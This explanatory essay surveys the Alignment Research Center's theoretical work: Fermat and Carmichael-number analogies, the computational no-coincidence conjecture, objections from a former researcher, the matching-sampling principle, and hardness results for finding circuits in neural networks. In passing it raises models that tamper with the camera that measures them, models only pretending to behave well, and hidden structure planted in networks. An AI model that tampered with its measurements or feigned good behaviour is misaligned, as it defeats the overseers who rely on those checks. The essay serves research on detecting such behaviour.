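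Some composite numbers also pass. The smallest that passes for every base a with which it shares no factor is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's theorem, a² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, as does a¹⁰ when divided by 11 and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore also when divided by 561. Such composites are called Carmichael numbers. There are seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

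A number n can therefore pass the test either because it is prime or because it is composite and several coincidences among its factors occur together. Suppose an AI system uses the test to search for a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Christiano's worry about cameras has the same form, because a system that searches for actions whose results look good on camera may find one that tampers with the camera.

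Squaring separates the two mechanisms. The usual way to calculate 2⁵⁶⁰ is by repeated squaring, which passes through these powers:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If y² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime p, then p divides (y − 1)(y + 1) and so must divide one of the two factors, which means y itself leaves a remainder of 1 or p − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is composite. The calculation also gives two factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and 66 shares the factor 33 with it while 68 shares 17.

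A test that checks for such values wrongly passes 561 as prime for only ten of the 560 possible bases. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases give this wrong result, so the chance that 20 random bases all do is below one in a trillion.

The conjecture survives this example because an efficient test can tell primes from Carmichael numbers. Without one, the Fermat test would have been a convincing counterexample. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient way to tell them apart. But the lack of a counterexample is limited evidence, as he recognises, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to make counterexamples easy to look for.

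Even if a test exists, an observer still has to find it. The ordinary Fermat calculation already produces all the numbers in the table, so someone who inspected it would see 67 followed by 1. But they would also need to know the fact about square roots of 1 to recognise this as a sign that the number is composite. Mathematicians had known about Carmichael numbers for decades before they developed efficient tests in the 1970s that can identify them as composite.

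A general method for strengthening the Fermat test without using facts about numbers would have made that discovery automatic. Christiano thinks this is a lot to expect of a general method. The stronger tests are also somewhat more complex than Fermat's, so a training process might find Fermat's test and miss the others. He hopes to describe a stronger test as a small change to the original, for instance by marking which parts of the calculation to randomise, but there is no known obvious way to do so. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, in a sense strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

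### The no-coincidence conjecture

A method for finding explanations can work only if explanations exist. ARC bases its belief that they do on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason.

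Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, turned this into a formal conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible Boolean circuits, in which the output of each gate determines its input. Let C be such a Boolean circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and a string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

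- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible Boolean circuits C, V accepts no π at all.

The string π plays the part of an explanation. Property P is the outrageous coincidence, because there are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random rearrangement of all the possible strings would send each of them to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that this happens to none of them is about

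(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ e raised to the power −2ⁿ.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance about 1,000 of them should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none does is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. If none does in a particular Boolean circuit, the circuit's structure presumably explains why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

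V may also accept some Boolean circuits that lack the property. Suppose C leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. For each setting of the first n bits, only 2ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, but the scrambling can send each of them to only 2²ⁿ possible outputs. The scrambled part therefore has about a 37% chance of sending none of them to an output that ends in n zeros. Having the property would then not be an outrageous coincidence, and V has to accept this structure as a possible reason for the property even when C turns out to lack it.

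This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. Any Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, π would be a short proof that D never outputs 1, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

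Neyman arrived at this version after simpler ones failed. He first considered Boolean circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could check this without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random Boolean circuit also give the same output on almost every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would not be surprising. ARC is still willing to revise the statement if V turns out to have another shortcut.

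Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, clarified in a discussion of the conjecture that coincidences need no explanation if we should expect them by chance. For example, ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. But property P is rare enough that ARC would not expect any Boolean circuit to have it by chance.

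There is little evidence for or against the conjecture so far. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible Boolean circuits, the circuits with the property had very obvious structure that explained it, but small circuits may be easy cases. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving the conjecture as an open problem. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because they may never rule out a pure coincidence.

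Even a proof would not show that an observer can find explanations. An explanation is a string that is short and quick to check, like a certificate for a problem in NP, but finding it may still be intractable.

### Facts with no explanation inside the model

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then wrote a sequence of posts about the obstacles to its plans. ARC has recommended the posts to its readers. He thinks the no-coincidence principle is at least somewhat plausible for mathematics. His main objection is that language models also learn facts about the world, and some of these have no explanation inside the model.

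Given "Barack", GPT-2 predicts "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the weights. Someone explaining the model would have to treat the pairing as a brute fact about its training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if explanations can rely on brute facts, the search for them might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, and so reveal nothing about whether the model was only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi did not see how to distinguish the brute facts an explanation can rely on from those it should not.

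Deciding how much effort to spend on each fact is also hard. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search for good explanations might therefore rediscover Newton's theory, which the model does not use. It could take far more computation than training and still miss the parts of the model that matter for safety. This objection applies directly to Christiano's conjecture, because training has to find only the facts that the model uses, while a search for explanations could go on indefinitely.

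The behaviour of some models also depends on things outside them, such as the software that runs the programs a model writes to solve problems. ARC answered that an explanation need only include as much as the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise for an explanation of what actually happens. By his account, ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

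### Doing at least as well as sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete aim. *Competing with sampling* proposes to judge an explanation by how well it predicts a network's average output, compared with running the network on random inputs. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Seeing such an event by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

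ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network for a question c and a random input x. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights, the question c, and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

average over c of (G − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x.

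This is the accuracy that an observer could expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its typical error must be at most a hundredth of the typical variation in the output. The question c is included because, if there were only one quantity to estimate, π could contain its value.

ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, G must deduce its answer from the network's structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are representative. Suppose the explanation suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone sampling inputs would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, unless it had a structural reason to expect the same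 output elsewhere.

So far, the principle only requires that a suitable explanation exists. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", requires that the explanation can be found. For every training procedure, there must be an explaining procedure that uses the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor longer, and produces a good enough explanation on average. This is a precise form of Christiano's conjecture, except that the word "mechanistic" is undefined.

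Because the explaining procedure shares training's random choices, it can follow the whole training run. Suppose a developer tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. Someone who watched can record why the developer kept it, but someone who sees only the finished weights may have no quick way to work that out. The conjecture could therefore hold for the developer and fail for an outside observer.

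By late 2025, ARC had reported an algorithm that matched sampling for estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every one of several random planes through its centre. It also had an experimental demonstration and a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. These are small steps towards explaining what training finds, because random networks contain no learned structure, and Livni and colleagues had already shown that fitting the output weights alone is easy.

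A 2026 reply to Matolcsi is evidently by Christiano, since its author mentions being back at ARC and Christiano announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. He no longer accepts brute facts about computation. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, he thinks an explanation should let us estimate that figure more accurately than playing out games would. He allows only facts about data from an unknown source, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to remain unexplained.

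He relies on simplicity to separate such facts from behaviour that needs explaining. A few weights can store the link between two names, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search biased towards simple facts would not start from it. He also thinks the new aim removes the problem of deciding which details deserve effort. A single explanation, about as long as the model, should help answer typical questions about the model, and the estimator works out unstructured details when someone asks about them.

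This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, and easier to prove wrong. Christiano acknowledges that it makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the plan's earlier steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet tested his answer about facts from the world. He plans to do so once ARC's methods can explain networks that solve purely computational tasks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still lists a way to deal with real-world data among the ingredients the plan needs.

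### Searching for internal circuits

Most researchers who study the insides of networks want something a person can use, typically a small circuit responsible for a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which also make up a large part of every transformer, and treated a circuit as a set of neurons.

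Suppose an observer wants ten neurons out of 1,000 that are enough, with all the others removed, to give the network's usual output on a certain input. Checking a proposed set takes one run, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to choose from. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem and several related ones are at least NP-hard:

| What the observer looks for | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
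|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output on its own | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that carries over the output for another input when given its values from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient internal circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
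| The number of sufficient internal circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | polynomial time | open |
| A sufficient internal circuit of any size, with one neuron whose removal breaks it | polynomial time | open |

In the first row, the observer asks whether an internal circuit exists that works for one input, or whether a single circuit exists that works for every input. Requiring it to work for every input moves the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the researchers' examples but not on others.

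Restricting the search to simple networks does not help much. A method that takes exponential time can still be practical if the exponential part depends only on some quantity k that stays small. With n = 1,000,000 neurons and k = 20, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about 10¹² steps, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10¹²⁰. Problems that have a method of the first kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, finding a small sufficient internal circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable, even when the number of layers, the size of the weights and the size of the internal circuit are all parameters. Finding neurons to remove, or to supply with values from another input, also remains hard under similar restrictions.

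They also ruled out several kinds of approximation for these problems, again under standard assumptions. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get within any desired percentage of it. No efficient randomised algorithm can find a correct answer with high probability for every network.

### Easier questions about internal circuits

Some less demanding searches are tractable. An observer can find neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another by running the network on both lists and checking each neuron separately.

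Adolfi and colleagues' most useful relaxation is the quasi-minimal internal circuit in the last row of the table. In a minimal internal circuit, removing any neuron changes the output. In a quasi-minimal one, the observer knows this of only one neuron, and many of the others may be unnecessary. The observer can find such a circuit by removing neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the last removal form the circuit, and the last neuron removed is the one known to be necessary. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. A similar relaxation works when the observer replaces neurons' values instead of removing the neurons.

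A widely used method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues also removes one component at a time, leaving it out if the model's behaviour changes little. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal internal circuits in general. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why its results are interesting but often include unnecessary parts and vary from task to task.

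Another tractable question is whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small chosen group. A group of 20 has about a million combinations to test, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

### Networks that training produces

These results concern the worst case, like Blum and Rivest's theorem, so they do not settle what an observer can find in a trained network. Training may rarely or never produce the networks that make these searches hard. The results on approximation also leave the question open. They rule out an efficient algorithm for which the number of networks it fails on grows only polynomially with network size, but an efficient algorithm could fail on exponentially many networks and still succeed on almost all of them.

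Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, for instance if many internal circuits could do the same job. They think the evidence points the other way, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. But this is evidence about today's methods, and better ones may exist. For given inputs, an observer can also translate the NP-complete searches into satisfiability problems and try a conventional solver, which often works reasonably well in practice.

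The hardness proofs also do not apply to Christiano's conjecture, because they concern small internal circuits and he does not require explanations to be small. ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the model itself. Without a size limit, the whole network is trivially sufficient, but it does not explain why it works, so ARC still needs a precise standard for explanations that rules out such answers without making the search intractable.

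Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who builds a network can plant structure in it that no efficient observer will find, but it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces such structure.
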